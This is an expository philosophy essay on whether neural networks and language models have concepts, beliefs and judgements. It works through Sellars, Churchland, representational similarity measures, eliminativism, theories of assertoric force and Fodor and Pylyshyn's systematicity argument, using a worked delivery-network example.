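According to Sachs, Sellars thought both were needed because thought requires *cognitive friction*, Sachs's term for some guarantee that the world constrains it. The rules of inference forbid a speaker to say both that the corridor is empty and that there is a chair in it, but they do not determine which is true. Someone could follow such rules perfectly while telling a consistent fairy tale. Sellars also pointed out that when people change their concepts, they do not change what they are responding to. The people who stopped classifying whales as fish were still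 looking at the same animals.

The theory of rules treats Mara's "It's raining" only as a *correct* response to rain, meaning one that accords with the rules. Picturing describes what actually happens between the weather and her internal states, in terms that a natural scientist could use. Sellars held that the mind can't signify anything in the world without this causal correspondence. A language model that had mastered every inference but pictured nothing would therefore not satisfy his account of thought.

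Picturing is not sufficient either. How well a tape matches a corridor is a matter of fact, but according to Sellars, anyone who thinks of the picture as *incorrect* is applying rules of criticism to it. The philosopher Huw Price, who has reworked the distinction, separates states that vary reliably with the environment ("e-representations") from states that have a place in a web of inferences ("i-representations"). Price thinks that some vocabularies track the environment much more than others, although all of them can be used to make assertions. If he is right, finding one kind of representation in a network is not evidence that the network has the other.

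### Pictures without language

Sachs reads picturing as a theory of non-linguistic representation, the kind animals use to find their way around. On this reading, a rat that has learned a maze pictures the maze without signifying anything. The reading also helps explain how children can learn to talk, since they must be able to tell apart the sounds and gestures around them before they have language. Sachs suggests that infants begin with pictures of their social surroundings and learn to signify later.

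Sellars's texts only partly fit this reading. His robot draws deductive conclusions and applies general resolutions to particular cases, and it is hard to see how a map alone would let it do this. In 1967 he also wrote of a "linguistic or conceptual picture", which implies that sentences, as physical items, can picture things too. Sachs is developing Sellars's idea as much as interpreting it, and he concedes that his version separates picturing from signifying more than Sellars intended.

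As a modern theory of picturing, Sachs proposes *predictive processing*, on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its model of what is causing that input. In the version he prefers, these models serve action, so they represent the surroundings selectively, in terms of what the animal can do there. He also concedes that they therefore lack the neat structural match that Sellars wanted. Koons and Sachs (2022), in *The Role of Picturing in Sellars's Practical Philosophy*, identify a related difficulty in Sellars's account: pictures have to connect with action to serve their function, yet he describes them in terms that seem static.

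Picturing is attractive for neural networks because it gives researchers something to look for other than inner sentences. They can ask whether the relations among a network's states match the relations among things outside it, as they have done with a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Such a match would not make any of the states a judgement. Sellars adopted the old principle that "the senses do not judge", and the robot's tape on its own is no more a judgement than the floor plan with the padlock is.

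### Churchland's case against inner sentences

The philosopher Paul Churchland accepted much of Sellars's outlook but rejected the idea that sentences are the basic medium of thought. One of his arguments, which Sachs traces to a 1979 book, concerns infants. Babies learn an enormous amount before they can talk, and Churchland regarded this learning as rational, in the sense of a healthy response to experience. He saw no evidence that it was accurate or useful to credit young infants with belief "that" something is so, and he suspected that people did so only to save the theory that all thinking is propositional. He then argued that adult learning is not different in kind from an infant's. If so, sentences are not basic to adult thought either, and the hope of finding the fundamentals of cognition displayed in human language is "as parochial as it is optimistic".

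In 2009, Churchland applied the same reasoning to evolution. Animals were dealing intelligently with their surroundings long before anyone spoke. Their cognition had its own standards, and Churchland thinks these are more like the usefulness of a map than the truth of a statement. Our ability to call assertions true or false makes human thinking look like a new kind of thing, which hides how much it shares with the thinking of other animals.

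Both arguments rely on an inference from the absence of speech to the absence of inner sentences, which Fodor rejected. He drew the opposite conclusion from similar facts, arguing in 1975 that children must be born with a language of thought because they could not learn a first language unless they could already think in another. Churchland and Fodor agree that infants think before they talk, but disagree about whether they think in inner sentences. Watching infants learn will not settle this unless the two theories predict different learning. The arguments are a bigger problem for Sellars, who modelled thinking on talk and held that children learn the two together. His best reply is probably one that Sachs makes available, that infants picture the world before they can make judgments about it.

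Churchland wanted to replace the sentential view with a theory of "epistemic engines", systems that use the energy reaching their senses to build a better and better model of the regularities around them. He had no detailed example in 1979 but later found one in neural networks.

### Concepts as regions in a space

In a network with three *hidden* units, meaning units between the input and the output, every input produces three numbers. We can treat these as a position in a room, given by the distances from two adjacent walls and the height above the floor. After training, photographs of dogs might all end up near the window, with cats nearby and cars by the door. The room is the network's *activation space*. Churchland proposes that the dog region is the network's concept of a dog, and that its distances from the other regions make it that concept. A layer of a modern network may have thousands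 of units, so nobody can visualise its space, but distance is defined the same way.

*How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) lists psychological findings in the proposal's favour. People largely agree about which things are similar. They recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one, as with "nurse" after "doctor", which makes sense if the two are close together in activation space. They also treat some members of a category as more typical than others, and the typical members could be those near the middle of the category's region.

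A region of this kind corresponds at most to a word. When a photograph produces an activation in the dog region, the network does something a little like thinking "dog". But the proposal does not explain how the network could represent that there is no dog in the garden, or that the cat will run if there is one. Maps have the same limitation. So even if Churchland is right about concepts, he still has to explain how they combine into complete thoughts.

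### Fodor and Lepore's objection

According to Churchland, two concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the same space. In 1992 Fodor and Lepore asked what makes it the same space. If one person's space has an axis for size and another's has an axis for danger, equal coordinates don't show that two concepts are similar. The axes would have to stand for the same things, and Fodor and Lepore called the question of whether they do "the old semantic identity problem back again". Churchland therefore seemed to have assumed the sameness of meaning he had set out to explain.

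Activation spaces are hard to compare across neural networks. Programmers usually start training from random weights, so the second unit, say, need not serve the same purpose in two networks that learn the same task. The networks may not even have the same number of units. Theories that define a concept's meaning by its role face the objection that communication and scientific psychology would be impossible if nobody could compare a concept's relations to other concepts across thinkers. The same objection applies here.

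Laakso and Cottrell accept that a concept's relations to other concepts determine its content, but argue that these relations can be compared across networks. They propose that two networks represent things in the same way if the distances between items follow the same pattern in both, even if the axes of their activation spaces differ.

Suppose networks A and C each have two hidden units and network B has three. The table shows each network's activations for three inputs, followed by the distances between those activations.

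| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (0, 0) | (2, 2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| cat | (5, 0) | (2, 2, 12) | (0, 12) |
| car | (0, 12) | (2, 26, 2) | (5, 0) |
| dog to cat | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| dog to car | 12 | 24 | 5 |
| cat to car | 13 | 26 | 13 |

Nobody can compare A's (5, 0) for a cat directly with B's (2, 2, 12), since the lists are not even the same length. But each distance in B is exactly twice the one in A. The usual measure of such agreement is the correlation coefficient,

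$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are corresponding distances in the two networks, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are their averages. It is 1 for A and B, because a difference of scale has no effect on it. Network C has the same number of units as A, but it groups dogs with cars, perhaps because it learned to sort things by whether a family takes them on outings. The distances in A and C both average 10, and they differ from that average by (−5, 2, 3) and (2, −5, 3). The correlation is −11/38, or about −0.29. By this measure A shares its concepts with B and not with C.

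### The colour experiment

Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data were readings of how much light each sample reflected at different wavelengths. In their first experiment they presented the same samples in four codes, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. Three of the codes used twelve of the readings, written as fractions, as binary digits or as bumps of activity spread over several units. The fourth was the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627, which still carried some information about colour because the list began with the reds and went on to the yellows.

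They trained five networks on each code, all with three hidden units but with different random starting weights. They then measured the distance between every pair of samples in each network's hidden layer and correlated these distances across networks. The correlations were always above 0.87 between networks trained on the same code. Between networks trained on different codes, they were above 0.8 when both codes used the light readings and somewhat lower when one of the networks had learned from list numbers.

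In the second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Those with three to ten agreed with each other almost perfectly if they shared a code (average correlation 0.93). The distances in their hidden layers correlated only weakly with those between the inputs (0.23 for light readings and 0.33 for list numbers), so the networks were not just copying the input. But the correlation between networks trained on light readings and networks trained on list numbers fell to about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought that shorter training was the most likely reason.

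These results answer Fodor and Lepore's claim that comparison is impossible, because networks with different axes, and different numbers of axes, can have measurably similar spaces. The evidence that thinkers with different senses end up with the same concepts is much weaker. The three codes that gave high agreement were already similar before training, with correlations between about 0.6 and nearly 1, while the one code that was really different gave lower agreement in the first experiment and little in the second. Laakso and Cottrell had also taught every network the same five colour words. Learning to separate five groups makes a network put samples with the same label close together and samples with different labels further apart, which by itself would produce a good deal of agreement.

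Matching distances also do not establish that two networks have the same concepts. Suppose a fourth network produced B's numbers for an oak, a pine and a spoon. Its distances would match A's perfectly, but its concepts would be different. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this result by labelling each point with the input that produced it, so they rely on an activation's cause as well as its place in the space. Determining what a region is about therefore requires a theory of content as well as a measure of similarity.

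### Comparing larger systems

Neuroscientists had a similar difficulty comparing computer models with brains, because brain cells do not correspond one to one with a model's units. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed a similar solution, which is to compare the pattern of similarities among items in one system with the pattern in the other. The method became popular in psychology and artificial intelligence as well, and researchers have since invented many alternatives. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the literature as "hopelessly replete with competing methods", with no agreement on what it means for two neural systems to be alike. A finding that two models have converged therefore applies only to the measure used, and another measure might give a different result.

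Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons can also lead to wrong inferences about mechanism, and suggest that this may explain why studies comparing deep networks with primate vision contradict each other. For example, if every dog in a set of test photographs is on grass and every cat is on a sofa, a network that responds to the animals and one that responds to the backgrounds may place the photographs at the same distances from one another, even though only the first has anything like a concept of a dog. To tell the networks apart, an experimenter would need photographs that break this pairing, such as one of a dog on a sofa.

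### Networks without separate beliefs

Networks might do without beliefs as well as concepts. In Sellars's story, Jones posits thoughts to explain behaviour, and people sometimes abandon what a theory posits. Chemists gave up phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released, whereas astronomers kept the planets when they corrected Ptolemy's theory of them. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, asked whether beliefs would be abandoned or kept if networks of a certain kind turned out to be the right models of human memory. They concluded that beliefs would be abandoned, as phlogiston was. This position is known as *eliminativism*.

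Ramsey and colleagues start from what common sense assumes about beliefs. One assumption is that a person can lose a single belief, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Another is that beliefs can act separately. Suppose Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. The butler then says that he spent the night at the hotel and came back on the train. Either belief would justify concluding that the butler is lying, and common sense holds that there is a fact about which one Clouseau actually used. Ramsey and colleagues call these assumptions *propositional modularity*, meaning that beliefs are distinct states with contents and that each can be active on one occasion and idle on another.

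They then built a network that seems to have no such states. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to classify 16 short sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false), until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. They encoded each sentence as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. The trained network also correctly classified two new sentences, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

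Network A has 16 inputs feeding four hidden units, which feed one output, giving it 68 weights. Training adjusted these weights to handle all the sentences together, and many of them contribute to every answer. No weight or group of weights seems to store only the information that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether that information played a part when the network answered a question about cats.

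They also trained a Network B on the same sentences and one more, "Fish have eggs". The differences between the two networks were spread through the weights, and none of them corresponded to the extra sentence, whereas two filing systems would differ by a single card. This led to another argument, which Fodor had suggested to them. We ordinarily take everyone who believes that dogs have fur to be alike in a way that helps to explain what they do. Networks A and B both store that information, as would countless others, but they appear to share nothing that a theory stated in terms of weights and units could identify.

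Ramsey and colleagues argued only that if networks that store information in this way correctly describe human memory at the psychological level, and not merely how the brain implements some other system, then there are no beliefs. They expected critics of neural networks to accept this conditional and argue that, since people plainly have beliefs, the networks must be the wrong account of memory.

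### Replies to the argument

One objection is that Network A is only a toy model. Ramsey and colleagues agreed, but pointed out that this does not affect their conditional claim. A more damaging objection is that the network might contain separate beliefs that are hard to see. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the system could still delete that sentence without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they could not rule out a hidden code of this sort and that finding one would seriously undermine their case, but they thought the critic should show that such a code was likely. Researchers can now test for one by trying to change a single stored fact in a trained model and checking what else changes.

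Other critics questioned the premise about common sense. Bogdan (2015) regards everyday talk about beliefs as a practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, not as a theory of the mind's internal design, so it commits nobody to a particular architecture. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* argues that a science can fail to vindicate such talk, usually called *folk psychology*, without showing it to be false. Tables and chairs are not among the basic items of quantum physics, but this doesn't imply that they don't exist. These replies work well against the general conclusion that beliefs do not exist. They are less effective for Clouseau, because many people would insist that there is a fact about which belief he reasoned from, and something in his head presumably has to make it a fact.

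Another suggestion was to identify beliefs with activations instead of weights. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units produce the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values define a point in a four-dimensional space, and no other sentence in the set produces the same point. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last, whereas the activation pattern exists only while the network processes the sentence. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even though they haven't thought about it today. Ramsey and colleagues also argued that the belief can't be the network's standing *disposition* to produce the pattern, because the same weights underlie all its dispositions and none of them can be active while the others are inactive.

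This answer is persuasive about beliefs, but a judgement is an event, so a pattern's short life doesn't rule out its being a judgement. However, Network A lacks a sequence of such events. It produces one hidden pattern and one output, and nothing follows from them, whereas Clouseau's thought about the hotel leads to his thought about the butler. In a transformer, later vectors depend on earlier ones, so one such event could bring about another.

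## What would turn an inner sentence into a judgement

Even if a network contains an activation pattern that means *the door is locked*, the pattern could be a supposition, a line from a story or part of a question. To be a judgement, it needs something more. One natural suggestion is a mark that the network attaches to whatever it takes to be true.

### Why a sign cannot supply the force

Suppose a star marks an inner sentence as judged true, as in "★ the door is locked". If the star is an ordinary part of the inner language, it can also occur inside longer sentences, such as "if ★ the door is locked, the key is at reception". Someone can think this conditional without judging that the door is locked, so the star doesn't mark a judgement there. A second star could mark the cases in which the first one counts, but it could also occur inside longer sentences, so a third would be needed, and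 so on without end.

Frege escaped this regress by placing his judgement stroke only at the front of a formula. Geach concludes that the stroke differs from every other logical sign because it only shows that someone is asserting the content of a sentence. Any other sign, unless it is superfluous, changes the content of the sentence it is added to.

Even a sign that never occurs inside a longer sentence can fail to produce an assertion, because people can use it insincerely. In *Moods and Performances*, Davidson (1979) considered adding a "strengthened mood" to the language solely for making assertions, but objected that "every joker, storyteller, and actor will immediately take advantage of the strengthened mood". An actor, for example, would use it to sound convincing.

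The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* reports R. M. Hare's reply that a society could have a convention by which uttering a certain expression always counted as performing a speech act, even on stage. Mitchell Green answered that asserting seems to require an intention to put something forward as true, and no convention can give a speaker that intention. Green does allow for weaker signs of assertion. Someone who asserts "If, as is the case, the globe is warming, then Antarctica will melt" is also committed to the claim that the globe is warming. But the phrase has this effect only if the speaker is asserting the whole sentence, and an actor might not be.

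The regress still applies to a network, though Davidson's point does not apply directly, because a network has no actor inside it to misuse its signs. An inner marker for "true" that also appears in suppositions is only part of the content. A number in the activations that was high only outside suppositions, stories and questions would be a better candidate for force, but it would have no effect if nothing else in the network responded to it. If the network drew conclusions from the marked contents and acted on them, this use would give the mark its force. Detecting a "true" marker with a probe is therefore not enough to detect a judgement.

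### One pattern in four texts

Philosophers have several accounts of what supplies the force, and an example makes them easier to compare. Imagine a network that manages deliveries for an office building. It reads texts, answers questions and sends each courier either to the side door or to reception. It normally prefers the side door, which is closer to the lifts. On four occasions it reads about that door:

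- A caretaker's report contains the sentence "The door is locked."
- In a novel set in the building, the hero tries the door and finds it locked.
- A note reads, "If the door is locked, the key is at reception."
- A visitor writes, "Is the door locked?"

Assume that on each occasion the network's activations include the same pattern, L, with the content that the door is locked. (In a real transformer the surrounding words would alter the vectors, so L would have to be something that the four sets of activations had in common.)

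### The belief box

On Fodor's account, L is a belief if it is in the "belief box", Schiffer's label for a certain role in inference and action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy only outlines this role. A sentence in the box serves as a basis for reasoning and combines with desires to produce action. For example, Mary walks to the refrigerator because she wants orange juice and believes there is some inside. If L has this role in the delivery network, then after reading the report the network should combine L with its goal of getting the parcel in and send the courier to reception.

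After the novel, L still supports inferences. The network can work out that the hero will need another exit and answer questions about the plot, but it should go on sending couriers to the side door. After the conditional, L helps the network connect a locked door with a key at reception, and after the question, L determines what the network has to find out. Inference alone therefore doesn't distinguish the report from the other texts. The difference depends on whether the network confines its conclusions to the story or supposition. François Recanati, quoted in the Encyclopedia's entry on assertion, similarly holds that force connects a content with the actual world. For this network, that world includes the building where the couriers are waiting.

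Action alone does not distinguish belief from desire, since both lead to action. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who shops from his wife's list while a detective writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the man buys margarine when his wife's list says butter, the mistake is in his shopping, whereas if the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. Similarly, suppose L is the inner sentence "The door is locked" and a camera shows the door standing open. The network should give up L if L is a belief, but send someone to lock the door if L is a goal.

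People also attribute beliefs that seem to correspond to no inner sentence. Daniel Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description helped predict the program's moves, although nothing in the program had that content. Fodor replied, as the Encyclopedia explains it, that a system can conform to a rule without representing it. His theory requires an inner sentence only for a thought that is a cause in the system's processing. So if a network sent every courier to reception regardless of what it read, an observer might say that it thought the side door was locked, but on Fodor's view it would have made no judgement about the door. On the day of the caretaker's report, it would behave the same way as a network that had judged the door locked, so researchers would have to examine the networks' internal states to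 tell them apart.

The main weakness of this account is that nobody has said how much of a belief's role a state must play to count as a belief. A model that can only write text can't take other actions, such as sending a courier. Someone could count its written answers as actions, since people act on them, or could insist that a belief must be able to guide more than words.

### Commitment and entitlement

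Robert Brandom explains assertion in terms of what others may hold a speaker to. When a caretaker asserts that a door is locked, she takes on a *commitment* to defend the claim if challenged, and she licenses others to rely on it. If she has tried the handle, she is also *entitled* to the claim. If she then says the door is wide open, her two commitments are incompatible and she can't be entitled to both.

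In *Assertion and Convention*, Green compares what different acts commit a person to. Someone who asserts that the door is locked is wrong if it is unlocked, is insincere if she does not believe it, and must give strong reasons if challenged. Someone who makes a sheer guess can also be wrong but need not give reasons. Someone who supposes that the door is locked is not wrong if it is unlocked, but she should still work out what follows. These differences carry over to conclusions. If the caretaker asserts that the door is locked but only conjectures that the key is at reception if the door is locked, she is committed to the key being there only as a conjecture.

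On Brandom's account, L could not be a judgement by itself, because commitments exist only where people hold each other to what they say. Similarly, according to the Encyclopedia, if a brain scan reveals that someone is trying to tell you that it will rain tomorrow, she has not yet told you, except perhaps if she is completely paralysed and can do no more than try. Someone who finds L by scanning the network has not found a commitment either. The network would also have to take part in a practice where others could challenge its claims. If asked how it knows that the door is locked, it should cite the report, and it should withdraw the claim if the report turns out to be a week old. If L came from the novel, the network would have to defend only the claim that the door is locked in the story.

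Brandom's account gives researchers something definite to test, but it makes private judgement depend on public practice. A caretaker who tries a door and walks on in silence has judged that it is locked, though nobody is there to hold her to that judgement. Brandom can reply that she has taken on a commitment that others could hold her to if they knew of it. This reply works for a network only if the network already takes part in giving and asking for reasons, and whether chatbots do so is a separate question.

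### What a state is supposed to do

*Are language models rational?* also appeals to norms, but ones that apply to internal states and do not require a conversation. Its argument starts from the difference between believing and imagining. If I imagine that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, my imagining is not defective just because I am not the chef. If I *believe* it, my belief is defective because it is false, even if it makes me more confident in the kitchen. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, and a state that is not subject to that standard is not a belief.

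According to the paper, the internal states of a base model have a different standard from beliefs, because developers trained the model only to predict text. A simplified and partly false picture of the world might predict the training text better than an accurate one, and it would then be doing what it was supposed to do. So even if the model contains a true picture of the world, that picture is not made up of beliefs.

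The same reasoning explains when a state ought to be *coherent*, meaning consistent with the system's other states. People should not believe both that Paris is in France and that it isn't, because they are trying to represent a world that contains no contradictions. A base model is trained to capture a body of text that contains many contradictions, so if it ends up with inconsistent states, it may have learned the text well. The coherence norm therefore applies to its states only if they are beliefs. If they are not, inconsistency among them is not irrational.

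The paper argues that further training can change this. If developers reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states may acquire the function of being true and so become beliefs. Connecting the model to a camera might have the same effect, and so might training it on text that someone chose because it was true. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough.

For beliefs that vary in strength, the paper proposes a measure. Ask the model "Is it the case that $p$?", and let $as(p)$ be the total probability of all affirmative answers and $ds(p)$ that of all negative ones. The model's *credence* in $p$, or how strongly it believes it, is then

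$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If the probabilities are 0.6 for assent, 0.2 for dissent and 0.2 for evasive replies, the credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If the aim of credences is accuracy, they should be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 that the door is locked and 0.6 that it is not, which add up to more than 1. The *Brier score* measures inaccuracy by adding the squared distances from the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. If the door is locked, the score is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. If it is not, the score is 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the scores would be 0.32 and 0.72, so the model would be more accurate whether or not the door was locked. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that credences which violate the laws of probability can always be improved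 on in this way.

The proof is a reason for something to be coherent only if it ought to be accurate. The formula gives a number for any language model, including base models, which by the paper's own argument generally have no beliefs. So a credence of 0.75 is not evidence that the model believes anything. The paper assumes the model has beliefs when it presents the formula as a measure of their strength, and it accepts that the formula would fail for a model that could lie.

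On this argument, if the delivery network's developers trained it only to predict text, L is not a belief even after the caretaker's report. If they also trained it to be truthful about the building, L could be a belief. But the network would still need L when it read the novel, where L is not supposed to be true of the real door. The purpose of the whole network does not determine which occurrences of L are beliefs. To separate the report from the novel, a defender of the argument has to assign functions to particular uses of a state, which requires something like the belief box after all.

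The paper admits two other difficulties. First, human raters can reward only what *they* believe to be true, so their feedback may not connect a model closely enough with the truth. Second, if a fine-tuned model contradicts itself, the contradiction might be a failure of rationality or a successful imitation of contradictory training data. Consistency would not establish belief either, since a careful reader can have a consistent understanding of a novel without believing it.

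### Predication as an act

The philosophers Peter Hanks and Scott Soames start from a different problem, which is how a thought can be true or false at all. A list containing the door and the property of being locked is neither true nor false, but the thought that the door is locked can be true. Hanks and Soames explain this by saying that thinkers *predicate* the property of the door. On their view, contents are true or false because of these acts of predication, and two people share a content when they perform acts of the same type.

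Hanks and Soames disagree about whether predicating already involves a commitment. Hanks thinks it does, because to predicate being locked of a door is to sort the door with the locked things, and someone who does this when the door is unlocked has made a mistake. Someone who only supposes that the door is locked performs the same act in a context that *cancels* its force, much as the stage cancels the force of an actor's lines. Soames thinks predication is neutral. On his view, someone who entertains the thought that the door is locked just predicates being locked of the door, and someone who judges that it is locked also endorses that predication.

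Geach's point about "if" clauses challenges Hanks's view, because it also applies to predicates and implies that none of them has assertoric force of its own. Hanks can reply that the force belongs to the act and not to the word, but he then has to explain how an act whose force has been cancelled still contributes a content that is true or false. Soames avoids this difficulty, but if neutral predication doesn't commit the thinker to any view of how things are, it is hard to see how it differs from thinking of the door and of being locked at the same time, and predication was supposed to explain that difference.

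Both views require the delivery network to have more than a pattern for the door and a pattern for being locked. It must also do something that counts as applying the second to the first. On Hanks's view, this act is already a judgement when the network reads the report, and something must cancel it when the network reads the novel, the conditional or the question. On Soames's view, the network performs the same neutral act in all four cases, and reading the report leads it to add an endorsement.

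Researchers could look for a cancelling signal or an endorsing one. A natural test is to give the network the bare sentence "The door is locked", with no indication of its source. If the courier goes to reception, L seems to guide action unless something stops it, as Hanks would expect. If the courier goes there only after the network learns that the sentence comes from a report, Soames's view fits better. The first result would be weak evidence for Hanks's view, however, because most plain sentences in a delivery system's messages are reports, and a network might learn to treat a bare sentence as a report even if predication itself has no force.

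### Accepting first and rejecting later

Geach suggested that thoughts might be assertoric by default, and borrowed an example from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza. A boy who thinks only of a winged horse, and doesn't know that none exist, cannot help assenting to the thought. Geach called this view a neat solution to the problem of how thought is related to judgement, but suspected that there might be fatal objections to it.

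The psychologist Daniel Gilbert developed the idea into a theory that people accept a statement in the course of understanding it, and that rejecting it takes a second step that requires effort. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum defends a broader version, on which people at first believe any thought they have that could be true or false, wherever it came from.

In 1990, Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone tested the theory by asking people to learn supposed Hopi words from statements such as "A monishna is a star". After each statement, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. Sometimes a tone then sounded and participants had to press a button quickly, which interrupted their thinking. Later they had to say which statements had been true. Interruption made little difference to the true statements, which they identified correctly 55 per cent of the time without it and 58 per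 cent with it. For false statements, interruption lowered the figure from 55 to 35 per cent, and participants more often misremembered them as true. If people first held each statement in mind neutrally and then labelled it, interruption should have affected true and false statements alike.

Later experiments cast doubt on this conclusion. Learning that a monishna is not a star tells a person almost nothing, so there is little to remember. In 2005, Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov used statements that were informative even when false and found that interruption no longer had this effect. Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder reported in 2013 that people who knew in advance which sources were reliable remembered which statements were false as well as they remembered which were true. These results make it unlikely that people automatically accept everything they understand, though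 they may still do so in some conditions.

If the delivery network worked as Gilbert describes, L would begin to steer couriers towards reception even when it came from the novel, and later processing would have to undo this. Hanks's view differs in timing, because a cancelling context can be in place before the predication occurs. In a standard language model, each token's vector draws only on the tokens up to that point, so a "suppose" that comes before "the door is locked" can influence how those words are processed from the start. Researchers could test for default acceptance by tracking how the choice of entrance develops from layer to layer. A lean towards reception that appeared in early layers and disappeared in later ones would fit Gilbert's theory, while no such lean at any layer would count against it.

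### Observations that would show force

Although these accounts disagree about what judging is, most of them imply that judging and entertaining should have different effects. It tells us little that L is present, or that it occurs alongside a "true" marker. Researchers would learn more by keeping L the same and changing its circumstances. The following observations would suggest that the network judges the door to be locked after reading the report, and only entertains this after reading the other texts:

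1. L changes where the network sends couriers after the report. After the novel, the conditional and the question, it affects only how the network deals with those texts.
2. When researchers remove L after the report, the courier goes to the side door again. When they remove it after the novel, the network's answers about the plot change and its deliveries do not.
3. Conclusions have no higher standing than the premises they came from. If the network has L from the report but has only a visitor's guess that the key is then at reception, it treats the location of the key as a guess.
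4. A camera image of the open door stops the network from relying on the report. It can still work out what would follow if the door were locked, because an open door does not refute a supposition.
5. When a second report describes the door as open, the network checks the door or decides which report to trust. When the novel contradicts the report, it does neither.

A network could produce many of these results just by sorting texts into types and acting on the reports. It would then register that a caretaker *asserts* that the door is locked, which is not the same as taking the door to be locked. To help separate the two, suppose an unreliable caretaker writes "The door is locked" every evening without checking, and the network has read complaints that establish this. His sentence is still an assertion, like any other caretaker's. If the network answers correctly that he has reported the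 door locked but still sends the courier to the side door, it is not simply adopting the force of what it reads.

Readers do sometimes learn facts from novels, and this novelist may have described the real building accurately, including a side door that locks itself at six. If the network checked this detail against the delivery records, found it correct and began sending evening couriers to reception, it would be relying on something that nobody had asserted to it.

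## Whether networks can have sentence-like structure

The delivery network's pattern L meant that the door was locked, but L, like the lamp on the control panel, could have lacked separate parts standing for the door and for being locked. Fodor argued that thoughts must have such parts because thinking operates on those parts. He concluded that any theory that explains the mind by networks must include them or fail.

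### Fodor and Sellars on inner sentences

In Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975), the meaning of a Mentalese sentence depends on its words and their arrangement, and thinking is computation over such sentences, much like the operations of a digital computer. Suppose a commuter believes the inner sentence "it is raining & the bus is late". A mechanical operation could extract whatever stands to the left of "&", giving "it is raining". The operation responds only to the sentence's form and needs no information about rain or buses, yet it never leads from a truth to a falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as Fodor's answer to how a mechanism can be rational. For Fodor, the two halves are literally parts of the conjunction, so whoever has the conjunction in her head also has each half there.

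Fodor's inner words belong to a language that differs from every spoken language and that nobody learns. Piccinini points out in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* that they must also be *digital*, meaning that each belongs to one of a finite number of types that the system can reliably tell apart, as readers can with letters. Sellars did not require inner words to have any of these features.

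Sellars compared thinking with computing. In 1954 he likened one part of learning a language to wiring a calculating machine so that someone can punch "information" in, and another part to the wiring that takes over from there. But according to Piccinini he meant this only as a partial analogy, so a thought of Sellars's kind could occur in a brain that does not compute digitally. Sellars and Fodor also disagreed about how much of the mind works with inner sentences. In *Between Fodor and Sellars*, Dong (2024) notes that Fodor extended the hypothesis of inner sentences to perception, whereas Sellars explained perception without it and accepted that some mental activity, such as imagining, is not linguistic.

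A network might therefore fit Sellars's description but not Fodor's. If Rosenthal is right that Jones's theory does not require inner words, L could be a judgement without having any parts. However, L would still have to play the role of "the door is locked" in inference, which includes leading to "something is locked". That conclusion also follows from "the safe is locked" and many other thoughts. A network with a separate, unstructured pattern for each thought would have to learn each of these inferences separately.

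Fodor's claim that nobody learns the inner words seems hard to reconcile with artificial networks, which begin with random weights. He argued that learning a concept means testing a hypothesis, for example that the C things are the green or triangular ones. To test it, the learner has to represent things as green or triangular, so she must already have the concept. Networks may be a counterexample, because training adjusts their weights gradually and does not seem to involve any hypothesis. Nicholas Shea argued in 2016 that this is genuine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that much depends on what "learning" means, since acquiring a concept might be more like catching a cold than confirming a hypothesis. Whether or not the process counts as learning, a network could end up with inner words that it did not start with.

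### The argument of 1988

*Connectionism* is the attempt to explain thinking by means of neural networks. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, raised an objection to it that philosophers still discuss:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry, and anyone who can infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and the bus is late" can do the same with other conjunctions.
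2. This is a psychological law and no coincidence, so a theory of thinking must explain it.
3. Structured symbols explain it, and nothing else does.
4. A connectionist theory either includes structured symbols or does not.
5. If it does, it only describes how the brain implements a symbol system.
6. If it does not, it leaves systematicity unexplained.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionism is not a rival to the symbolic account of thought. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, replied that they had exaggerated how systematic thought is. But most of the debate has been about whether only symbols can explain this systematicity.

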